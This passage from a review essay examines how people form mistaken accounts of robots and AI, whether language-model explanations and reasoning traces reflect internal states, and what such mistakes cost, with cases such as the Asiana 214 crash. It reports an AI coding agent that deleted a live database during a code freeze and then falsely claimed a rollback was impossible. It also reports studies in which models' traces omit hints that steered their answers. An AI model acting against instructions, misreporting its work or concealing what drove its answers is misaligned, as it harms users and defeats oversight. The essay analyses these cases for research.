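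The defensive advice was the bigger problem. The adviser tended to send out several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy arrived, while players scored better if they waited and sent them gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

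That conclusion is based on what players changed, not on what they said. A player might have suspected that the defensive advice was wrong but changed the attack because they didn't know how to improve on that advice. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players saw attack timing as the easiest thing to adjust. The researchers also asked players after each game when each adviser had been wrong. Comparing those answers with the advisers' actual mistakes would test for misplaced blame more directly.

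The same problem could arise with software agents that divide a task among several language models. Jang and Sundar expect some users to see such a system as a single agent. They expect others to take agreement between its parts as a sign that the answer is right, even if all the parts share the same mistaken assumption. Their position paper does not test either prediction.

### Which studies check beliefs against the machine

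The studies differ most in what they compare people's answers with, if anything.

| Study | What it measured | What it checked this against | Comparison without an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortham and colleagues | Accounts in people's own words | The robot's drives and behaviour | Yes |
| Stange and Kopp | Ratings of the robot's behaviour | Nothing | Yes |
| Ambsdorf and colleagues | Ratings and bets | Nothing, though the robots were equally skilled | Yes |
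| Matarese and colleagues | Test answers | The power plant's rules, not the agent's | Only with no agent at all |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Requests in chat logs | What the chatbot could do | No |
| Lincroft and colleagues | Test answers | How language models work in general | No |
| Parakh and Feigh | Changes of strategy | Which strategies scored best | No |

Wortham's experiments, including the spoken version, are the only ones that checked people's accounts of a particular machine and also compared people who had an explanation with people who did not. They give good evidence that a truthful explanation can correct some false accounts of a simple robot and supply some missing ones. Whether this extends to a language model is uncertain, because nobody can label its internal state as neatly as the robot's six drives.

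The claim that people invent a false account when a machine does not explain itself has weaker support than its frequent repetition suggests. Researchers could test it cheaply by repeating the R5 experiment, scoring "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, and asking people how sure they were of each answer. If most people without a display said they didn't know, the main problem with machines that do not explain themselves would be ignorance, which is easier to correct than a false belief and probably less dangerous.

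## Whether a language model's explanations describe its internal state

The display for Wortham's robot R5 could correct people's accounts of the robot because its information came from the software that chose the robot's behaviour. When "Sleep" lit up, the robot was running the part of its program with that name. An explanation can correct a false account only if it is true of the system, and this is much harder to establish for a language model, which produces explanations in the same way as the rest of its text.

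### Reading out a goal and writing an explanation

Suppose a programmer wants a delivery robot to answer the question "Why did you stop?" She could write a sentence with two blanks that the software fills from the planner's log: "The floor ahead has a 0.6 probability of being unsafe, and my limit is 0.3." The planner used the same two numbers when it stopped the robot. If the probability had been 0.2, the robot would have kept going. The explanation can still be wrong, for instance if the software reads an old log entry, but an engineer could find that mistake by comparing the sentence with the log.

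Now suppose a language model steers the robot. It receives a description of the scene and outputs "stop". When someone asks why, it writes, "There may be a drop ahead." Someone checking this explanation would have only the network's activations to compare it with, not a stored goal or rule. The explanation may be right, but the model could just as easily have written it if some other detail in the description had caused the stop.

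Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own output is not a report of the mechanism that produced it. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the model runs again and predicts one word after another to suit the new request. The explanation could report the mechanism only if the model could draw on the training data, its parameters or the activations behind the first output while writing it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, but in Sarkar's view it doesn't connect the explanation to the mechanism. He calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to explain.

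Sarkar's example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it said yes and told them they could find it in legal databases. This was a false statement about the law, not about the model's workings, but the lawyers made the mistake that concerns Sarkar by treating a second output as if it came from something with inside knowledge of the first. He still thinks a model's explanations can be useful. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, not how the network produced it.

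Most language models are transformers, a type of network that can draw on the activations it computed for earlier words each time it produces a new one. Some information about how the model reached its answer is therefore still available when it writes the explanation, though the model may not have learned to put this information into words. The fact that the explanation comes from a later run doesn't show that it is wrong, since people also explain their behaviour after the event and are sometimes right.

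Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models can misdescribe how they calculate. In the best-known example, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum and another computed its last digit, 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method children learn at school, of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The school method also gives 95, so a user who checked the explanation would have found nothing wrong with it.

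### Hints that explanations leave out

Tracing a calculation through a network is slow and often impossible, so many researchers give a model a reason to choose a particular answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this test to reasoning traces and found that the traces often omitted hints the models had used.

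*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning trace with the answer that users see in 10,506 cases where one of 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. A user who read only the answer would therefore have seen a sign of the hint about a third of the time, while one who also read the trace would have seen it about 88% of the time. The share of cases in which only the trace mentioned the hint varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

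A keyword search can find a mention of the hint, but it can't show whether the model's text presents the hint as the reason for the answer. A trace would count as mentioning the hint even if it noted the professor's opinion and then described the answer as worked out independently. In *Lie to Me* (2026), overall faithfulness was 69.7% when a Claude model graded the explanations, but 82.6% under a second method that combined keyword patterns with another model. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that invited the model to agree with someone. Young had found that models acknowledged this kind of hint most openly, but some of those acknowledgments may be only passing mentions of the professor.

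*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted the reason in the model's reasoning trace. In one example, it inserted a sentence telling the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In a more extreme version, the sentence gave hatred of humans as the reason. The paper reports that these insertions changed what the models wrote, but the models' later explanations were unfaithful because they did not disclose this influence. The milder version is useful because developers train models not to express hatred, and that training alone might keep the extreme reason out of an explanation.

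Hint tests also have weaknesses. A model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single changed answer might be due to chance. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat one run as definitive evidence. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. In that case, the model is explaining an answer it might not have given if the user had only asked the question.

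The tests also provide little evidence about how accurate a model's explanations are when nobody has planted anything. A model that omits a professor's hint from its explanation might still describe accurately how it weighs a patient's symptoms. As models improve, misleading hints change their answers less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to study.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

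Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested ordinary explanations by asking whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second language model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts what the first model will answer about a similar patient, whose description differs in one or two details.
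3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in front of it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer about the similar patient.

They score the explanations by the share of the possible improvement that they deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%, because they removed a third of its errors. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictor less accurate.

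Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, using five different predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains between 11% and 36.5%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points in raw accuracy. The explanations helped most with predicting diagnoses of diabetes (43%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%).

This is good evidence that the explanations contain true information about how the models behave, but weaker evidence that the information comes from the models' internal states. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations written by an unrelated model that had reached the same answer, and these improved predictions nearly as much. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 family, whose own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the other models' explanations. It was smallest for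 Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%. A model with no access to the original model's activations could therefore provide roughly 90% of the benefit.

Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage, which was small but consistent across all five families of models, as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from reasoning traces, which only the model can read, but the Gemma models had an advantage too, and they write no traces. The advantage could also arise because the same training shapes both a model's decisions and what it writes. A model that has learned to weigh chest pain heavily may also tend to mention it when heart disease comes up. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour better than an outsider's, even if the explanation didn't draw on the activations that produced the particular answer.

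Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have expected it to go straight on again when the researchers swapped the men and the women. Instead it chose to swerve, so the men died both times.

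That pattern, which looks like a hidden bias, did not hold more widely. When models predicted people's incomes, for instance, their explanations were most likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, while changes of sex or race made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts and were not hiding a social bias.

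Random variation explains about a third of the gap between the measured gain of 35.6% and a perfect 100%. Qwen3-32B answered the same question differently on different runs, so even always predicting its most likely answer would have produced a gain of only 77.8%.

All the predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations would help a person. It also used yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, which is very different from asking a coding agent why it deleted a file. But a gain of this size could be useful to a user who mainly wants to know what the model will do with the next patient, whether or not the explanation describes the network.

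### Planting a concept in the network

To find out whether a model can report on its own activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, sets four conditions for saying that a model has introspected, meaning that it has described its internal state by drawing on that state:

- **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
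- **Grounding:** the description would have been different if the state had been different.
- **Internality:** the state affects the description directly, not through text the model has already written and can read back.
- **Metacognition:** before or while it writes the description, the network represents the fact that it is in this state.

A language model that describes itself as a transformer meets the first condition but probably not the second, because it learned the description in training and would give it without examining anything.

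Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a similar prompt without capitals. This left a pattern that roughly represented "all caps". He added the pattern to the network while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

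Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 managed this in only about 20% of trials, even when Lindsey injected the concept at the best place and strength, and the other models he tested did worse. He describes failure as the norm and warns that the model may invent the details it adds, such as how the thought felt. He did not test the fourth condition directly, though he designed the questions so that just saying the concept would not be enough.

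Such an experiment needs trials without an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a prompt stating that half the trials will include an injected thought. A model that always claimed to detect one would be right half the time. It would be much less likely to name the concept correctly by chance.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that an account can depend on the internal state and still be false. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident, which was roughly true. He then repeated the trial, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from just before the word. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its earlier activations, as the grounding condition requires, but was wrong about the word's origin, because Lindsey had inserted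 the word both times.

A model's reports may also cover only a small part of what happens inside it. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers searched Claude's network for patterns that make it more likely to produce a particular word later. They asked Claude to pick a sport silently and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strongest, and when they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". They also gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared although the word was not in the text, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

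These patterns accounted for less than a tenth of the network's activity and covered a few dozen concepts at a time. Claude could be expected to report them, because the researchers had looked for patterns that influence what it writes. The researchers then gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered that it was French. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, relying on activity outside these patterns. So a report can accurately reflect one part of the network while another part produces the behaviour that the user wants explained.

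These experiments are evidence against the strongest reading of Sarkar's argument, which is that a model's account of itself could never reflect its internal state. They don't show that everyday explanations reflect that state, because naming one planted concept is much simpler than explaining why a model recommended one treatment over another.

### What readers make of a reasoning trace

Even if a trace does influence the answer, readers may misunderstand how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace affect later ones. To find out whether a target sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept every other sentence before the target and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different from the original,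 they counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence.

The researchers excluded the sentence immediately before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence may write it again. They also turned off randomness in the model's choice of words, so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or below as a change and ratings of 8 or above as no change, and left out everything in between.

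The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had each solved the same 15 school maths problems. The researchers turned the traces into 50 multiple-choice questions and gave all of them to 80 people with university degrees. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose deletion would change the target. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

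One of the problems was about a man named James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. How many metres does he run in a week? (The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540.) The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the four options were:

- **A:** "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- **B:** a sentence that restates the problem, including the fact that "each sprint is 60 m"
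- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Option B looks right because it gives the length of a sprint, which the target sentence repeats. But deleting B made no such difference, presumably because the model could still read that length in the problem.

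Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, and scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Agreement among participants was not a reliable guide either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option. These majority answers were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to the main text. Only 40% is possible with 25 questions, since 10 correct answers make 40% and 11 make 44%. With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 23% to 59%.

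The results for the two models were very different, although Levy and colleagues describe a universal failure. People were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1's traces, well above chance, but only 20.9% of the time about Qwen's, which is below chance. This suggests that readers of Qwen's traces tended to favour the wrong kind of sentence rather than just guessing, perhaps because they looked for relevant facts, which is a natural way to read the sprint example.

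The larger problem is that deletion measures a sentence's effect on what the model writes next, which can differ from its effect on the answer. In the sprint example, deletion changed the text that followed, but nothing suggests that it would have changed the answer of 540. In another problem, someone buys 16 glasses at \$5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model had already worked out the correct total of \$64 when it wrote "Wait, is that right?" That question depended on the model's first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went straight to stating the total. The opening words affected whether the model paused to check, but they were not a reason for the answer.

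Even some of the dependencies that people identified correctly were about wording rather than calculation. In a problem about a dance class, most participants correctly saw that the target sentence "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on "Let me calculate 25% of 16." Without that sentence, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which is the same calculation.

Deletion can also miss real reasons. If two sentences in a trace contain the same fact, deleting just one won't change the answer, so neither will count as an influence, even if deleting both would change it. Option B may be an example, since the problem also gave the length of the sprints.

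The study therefore shows that people are bad at predicting how a model's next sentence will change when an earlier one is removed. This is a good reason not to read a trace as a record of how each step led to the next. The study doesn't show that people misunderstand why the model reached its answer, or that traces are useless for checking answers. In the exam-problem experiment, people who saw a trace were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they could have done this without knowing which sentences the model had relied on.

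A more direct test would let the model finish after each deletion and ask people which deletions would change the final answer. It would need harder problems than those Levy and colleagues used, which were easy so that participants could follow them. Both models solved them all, possibly without needing the trace. Even on hard problems, the trace may not show the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

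## What a mistaken account costs in interaction and safety

The argument that machines should explain themselves ends with a warning that misunderstanding them can endanger people. But a false account does no damage until it changes what someone does. With the delivery robot in the office doorway, this could happen in several ways:

- The woman who thinks it is waiting for her steps into its path (a wrong prediction).
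- An attendant who thinks it always frees itself leaves it blocking a fire exit (a failure to intervene).
- The man who thinks a wheel has jammed shoves it while it is working out another route (a needless intervention).
- A manager who thinks it is broken stops using it (disuse).

To show that a false account caused harm, an investigator has to establish that the person believed it, that it guided what they did, and that they would have fared better with a true one. Most experiments establish one or two of these. Air accident investigators sometimes come close to establishing all three, because they have recordings of the flight, can interview the crew and can test in a simulator what would have happened otherwise.

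### Mode confusion

An airliner's automation has many modes, and the same control can have different effects in each. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Drivers can make a similar mistake with cruise control if they tap the brake and then wait for the car to return to its set speed. The car keeps slowing down because braking has switched the system to standby.

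### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 landing at San Francisco struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 passengers and crew suffered serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the accident partly to the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation.

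Two systems matter here. The autopilot steers the plane, including pitching its nose up or down, and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers that control engine power. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. A third pilot observed from behind. The aviation writer James Albright reproduces long passages of the full report, which give the sequence almost second by second:

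1. At 11:26:25, the plane was about 3.5 nautical miles from the runway and too high. The autoflight system changed to "flight level change" mode, which the pilot had apparently selected to descend faster. But he had already set a target altitude of 3,000 feet, in case he had to abandon the landing, and the plane was at about 1,550 feet. The system therefore began to climb.
2. About three seconds later, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This override put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.
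3. At 11:26:43, the instructor switched off the pilot's flight director, a display that guides steering, but left his own on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed.
4. At 11:27:15, the plane was 500 feet up and had slowed to the correct 137 knots. But the engines were idling and it was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The airline's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing, and they carried on.
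5. At 11:27:31, the plane was at 219 feet and its speed was down to 122 knots.
6. At 11:27:39, a warning chimed at 124 feet and 114 knots. About three seconds later, the instructor called out "speed" and pushed the levers forward.
7. At 11:27:50, the plane hit the seawall.

The pilot told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on. He thought that if he moved the levers by hand, it would take over again when he let go. He also expected it to add power if the plane got too slow, as a protection system did on the Airbus he had flown before. He could not recall whether he had pressed the flight level change button, but thought it made no difference.

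Other pilots made similar mistakes, so the evidence does not rest only on an account given after a crash, which may be self-serving. Investigators described much the same sequence to four Asiana instructors. Two answered correctly, one wrongly predicted that the levers would advance once the pilot released them, and one did not know what mode the autothrottle would be in. In 2010, a US government test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed when the autothrottle of a Boeing 787, which works in essentially the same way as the 777's, did not maintain speed.

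The false account also helps explain why the crew did not watch their speed. In *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), two of the investigators describe how expectations guide where a pilot looks. The crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they focused on other things. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the plane was too slow, and the pilot flying took at least 24.

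The pilot believed the autothrottle would add power. William Bramble, one of the investigators, told reporters that a properly engaged autothrottle "likely would have increased power about 20 seconds before impact" and that this might have prevented the accident, according to ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*. A correct account of the system might also have saved the plane, but the pilot would have had to watch the speed and add power himself. Tests suggested he had time, since a crew that abandoned the landing 11 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the ground.

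The NTSB did not divide the blame into percentages. It named four probable causes, and the pilot's misunderstanding bears mainly on two of them:

| Probable cause | Role of the false account |
|---|---|
| The crew mismanaged the descent | Small. It began miles earlier, and the pilot had little practice at this kind of approach |
| The pilot unintentionally switched off automatic speed control | Direct |
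| The crew did not monitor the speed adequately | Large, along with workload and fatigue |
| The crew abandoned the landing too late | Indirect. Investigators cited surprise, poor communication and confusion over whose decision it was |

The NTSB also listed five contributing factors. The first was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. According to *Operational Factors*, slides from the NTSB's meeting on the accident, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention that switching off both flight directors would restore speed control.

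The accident is good evidence that a false account of a machine can contribute to deaths, but weaker evidence that the machine failed to inform the pilots. Their displays showed the word "HOLD" at the top, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds. A ground instructor also said he had warned the pilot's class that the autothrottle did not always maintain speed, though he called this an "anomaly" when Boeing had designed it to work that way. The display was accurate but gave only the name of the mode, so a pilot who did not know what HOLD meant for his speed could have read it and still expected the autothrottle to add power.

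One crash also does not show how dangerous the belief was. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board, was convinced that such misunderstandings were fairly common, so many pilots must have held them and landed safely. In this case the false belief coincided with a rushed approach, tired pilots and a display that nobody was watching.

### Following a robot that had already failed

People can also rely too much on a machine without being given any explanation. In the best-known demonstration, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher was steering the robot. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a fire alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was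 pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

The main experiment had 26 participants. The robot had gone straight to the conference room for 13 of them and taken a roundabout route for the other 13. All 26 followed it in the emergency.

The researchers then ran three small follow-ups with 16 more participants, trying harder to discourage people from following the robot. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down. In one follow-up, with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Robinette told R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All 26 in the main experiment had followed it, so 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have done so too.

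All 13 people followed the robot after it had performed badly, but the group is so small that the 95% interval for the true rate extends down to about 75%. It is also debatable whether most of these people over-relied on the robot, because in the main experiment it pointed to an actual exit. Only the people it sent towards the dark room got clearly bad directions.

The experiment is weaker evidence of what participants believed. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, suggested in the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) that people think such robots know more about the world than the robots actually do. That would be a false user-made account. But Wagner also reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that few participants noticed the exit sign and that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Someone who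 has not seen another way out, or who suspects the fire is fake, may follow the robot without thinking it knows anything special.

The robot gave no reasons, so the result is evidence that over-trust doesn't come only from explanations. But the study didn't test a version of the robot that explained itself, so we can't tell whether an explanation would have made people more or less careful.

### What the robot's message changed

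Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, made that comparison in a computer simulation. A robot led participants through a virtual office to a meeting room, taking them in a figure of eight around some cubicles on the way. When an emergency began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. About 60 people saw each message, and the researchers took the no-message group from an earlier study.

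| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| … because I am a robot | 25% |
| … because I am an emergency robot | 32% |
| … because I know the closest exit | 44% |

Only the last two messages significantly increased the figure compared with no message. The empty reason, "because I am a robot", raised it by three points over a plain request, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that any reason will persuade people. Participants seem to have responded to what the message claimed. But the most persuasive claim was misleading, because the two exits were equally far away.

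That also means nobody lost anything by following the robot. The experiment measured how explanations affect compliance, and any harm from that compliance has to be inferred.

Compliance was far higher in the building (26 out of 26) than in the simulation (12%), although the two set-ups differed in many ways. The building had no crowd to follow, and the robot there had its job title written on its side. In the simulation, a message with much the same meaning as that title raised compliance to 32%, so Robinette's participants may have had something close to an explanation.

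### Complying despite doubts

People often go along with faulty machines even after noticing the faults, which suggests that false accounts are not the main reason they comply. *Overtrusting robots* describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, some of which would damage property or reveal private information. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to do what it asked.

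Wagner's slides summarise another case, from Booth and colleagues, in which a robot asked students who had recently received a security warning to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

These people may have been polite or curious, or assumed that someone responsible was in charge of the robot. Whatever the reason, correcting their account of the robot probably would not have been enough to change their behavior. A false account can lead to over-reliance, but people can also over-rely on a system without holding one.

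### An agent's false report about a deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then gave Lemkin a detailed account of what it had done. Fortune (2025) and LatestLY quote from his posts about the exchange, and parts of that account can be checked:

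| What the agent told Lemkin | What is known |
|---|---|
| It had run commands without permission | Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and called this unacceptable |
| It had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible | False. The rollback worked |
| It had destroyed "months of work" | Doubtful. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, and the data came back |
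| It had panicked when its queries came back empty | Unverified |

The nine days come from an interview with the chief executive, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The last claim, like other explanations language models give of their own behaviour, may not describe anything in the network. The claim about the rollback mattered more, because Lemkin had a decision to make. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own description of the feature, which correctly included database changes among the things a rollback restores, but the agent's confession sounded like inside knowledge.

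The agent had already deleted the data when it made the false claim, so Lemkin's belief did not cause the deletion. If that belief had led him to give up on recovering the data, the loss could have become permanent through a failure to intervene. But he found that the rollback worked, so the measurable harm was some delay and a good deal of alarm. Lemkin's posts are the main public evidence of what the agent wrote, although Replit's response confirms the deletion.

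Lemkin also wrote that he would never trust Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The false claim may have made his reaction stronger, since he believed for a time that he had lost everything. But some distrust is reasonable when an agent deletes a live database against instructions, so his reaction would not count as disuse caused by a mistaken account.

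### Costs in everyday use

Accidents and deleted databases are rare. More often, a false account would waste some of a user's time or money, or frustrate them, and researchers have measured these smaller harms only in some cases.

In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, accepting a wrong judgement from the AI cost players four times as much as overriding a right one. One player took the larger loss because she misjudged which objects the AI got wrong. This links her false account closely to its cost, although the researchers inferred her beliefs from her choices. The relative costs would be different in other settings. An operator who keeps stopping a production line that is running properly might lose more than one who lets through an occasional defect.

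The most direct evidence on efficiency is Kumar, Edan and Bensch's finding that interactions with a robot went faster and succeeded more often when the mismatch was smaller. Their study doesn't show whether the mismatch or the poorer performance came first. A person struggling with a task for some other reason may both take longer and lose track of what the robot is doing.

Workload raises the same problem. A user with a false account of a machine may have to work harder to make sense of it, but the Asiana investigators found that workload can also help a false account persist. Pilots monitor automation less when they are busy flying by hand, so the crew's workload helped keep them from noticing that their account was false. A study that found more false accounts among overloaded users would not show which had caused the other.

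Explanations also take time. In a second experiment, Nayyar and colleagues compared the short message about the closest exit with a long one describing the emergency and the robot's abilities. The long message persuaded no more people (39%, compared with 42%) and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. The reported p-value for the delay is .004, but the test statistic corresponds to about .05, so the evidence is weaker than reported. Still, a designer who wants to prevent false accounts in an emergency has to weigh the benefit of an explanation against the time people spend reading it.

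The evidence on disuse is mostly hypothetical. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, imagine a care robot for elderly people. Patients who fear or distrust the robot may refuse it and miss treatment they need, while patients who trust it too much may keep using it after it has broken down. Both outcomes are plausible, but the paper reports no case of either. To measure the harm from refusal, researchers would need to know why patients refused the robot and whether it would have helped them. Investigators could reconstruct the Asiana crash from the flight recorders, but a patient who turns a robot away leaves much less evidence, so this kind of harm is easy to miss.

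## Remedies that correct the user's account of the agent

Researchers in human-AI teaming, who study people and agents working on shared tasks, have tried to prevent these problems by improving the user's mental model of the agent. Their remedies act at different times. Before a misunderstanding arises, the agent can choose behaviour that the user already expects. While the agent works, a display can show its goals, its reasoning and what it will do next. Once the agent has chosen a plan or finished a task, it can explain what it did, or the team can review the events together.

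### Behaving as the user expects

Behaviour is "explicable" if it makes sense given what the user already believes about the agent, so the user needs no explanation. To produce it, the agent needs its own model of the task and an estimate of the user's model of it. It then looks for a plan that is, in the user's model, about as good as the best plan the user could think of.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, compared the cost of a robot's plans with the number of corrections needed to justify them. In their simulation, a robot searched a damaged building while a commander outside followed its progress on an old map that did not show fallen rubble. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. Explicable plans, which already made sense on that map, needed no corrections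 but had an average cost of 16. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. The averages come from partly different maps, so the threefold difference in cost between the best and explicable plans is only a rough guide.

Sometimes no explicable plan exists, as when rubble blocks the corridor that the commander expects the robot to use. Explicable behaviour also leaves the false account in place and may strengthen it, since a commander who sees the robot follow the old map has more reason to believe the map. It doesn't always satisfy people either. Participants asked for an explanation of about a third of the explicable plans, even though these were the best plans on their own maps. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that this happened because the scoring made people cautious and because people can't always work out which route is best.

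A related approach is for the agent to act so that its plan is easy to guess. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a robot that can fetch either of two medical kits while an observer sees only how many steps it has taken. The robot picks the kit it can reach by fewer routes, because the observer then has fewer possibilities to consider.

### Displays while the agent works

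*Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 review from the US National Academies, distinguishes display transparency, which gives people a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, from explainability, which provides the reasons afterward. The committee expected people in fast-moving work to rely mainly on the display, and expected explanations to improve their mental models of the system for next time.

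Designers often sort the contents of a display into three levels, which *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) sets out. For the delivery robot in the doorway, they might look like this:

- **Level 1, current state:** "Stopped. Floor sensor active."
- **Level 2, reasoning:** "Possible drop ahead. Looking for another route."
- **Level 3, projection:** "Turning round in five seconds."

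The woman who thinks the robot is waiting for her could read the first message without changing her mind. The second message contradicts her account. The third message might keep her out of the robot's way even if she never learns why it stopped. In the Asiana cockpit, the word "HOLD" was a Level 1 message, but the pilot needed a Level 3 message that nothing would maintain his speed.

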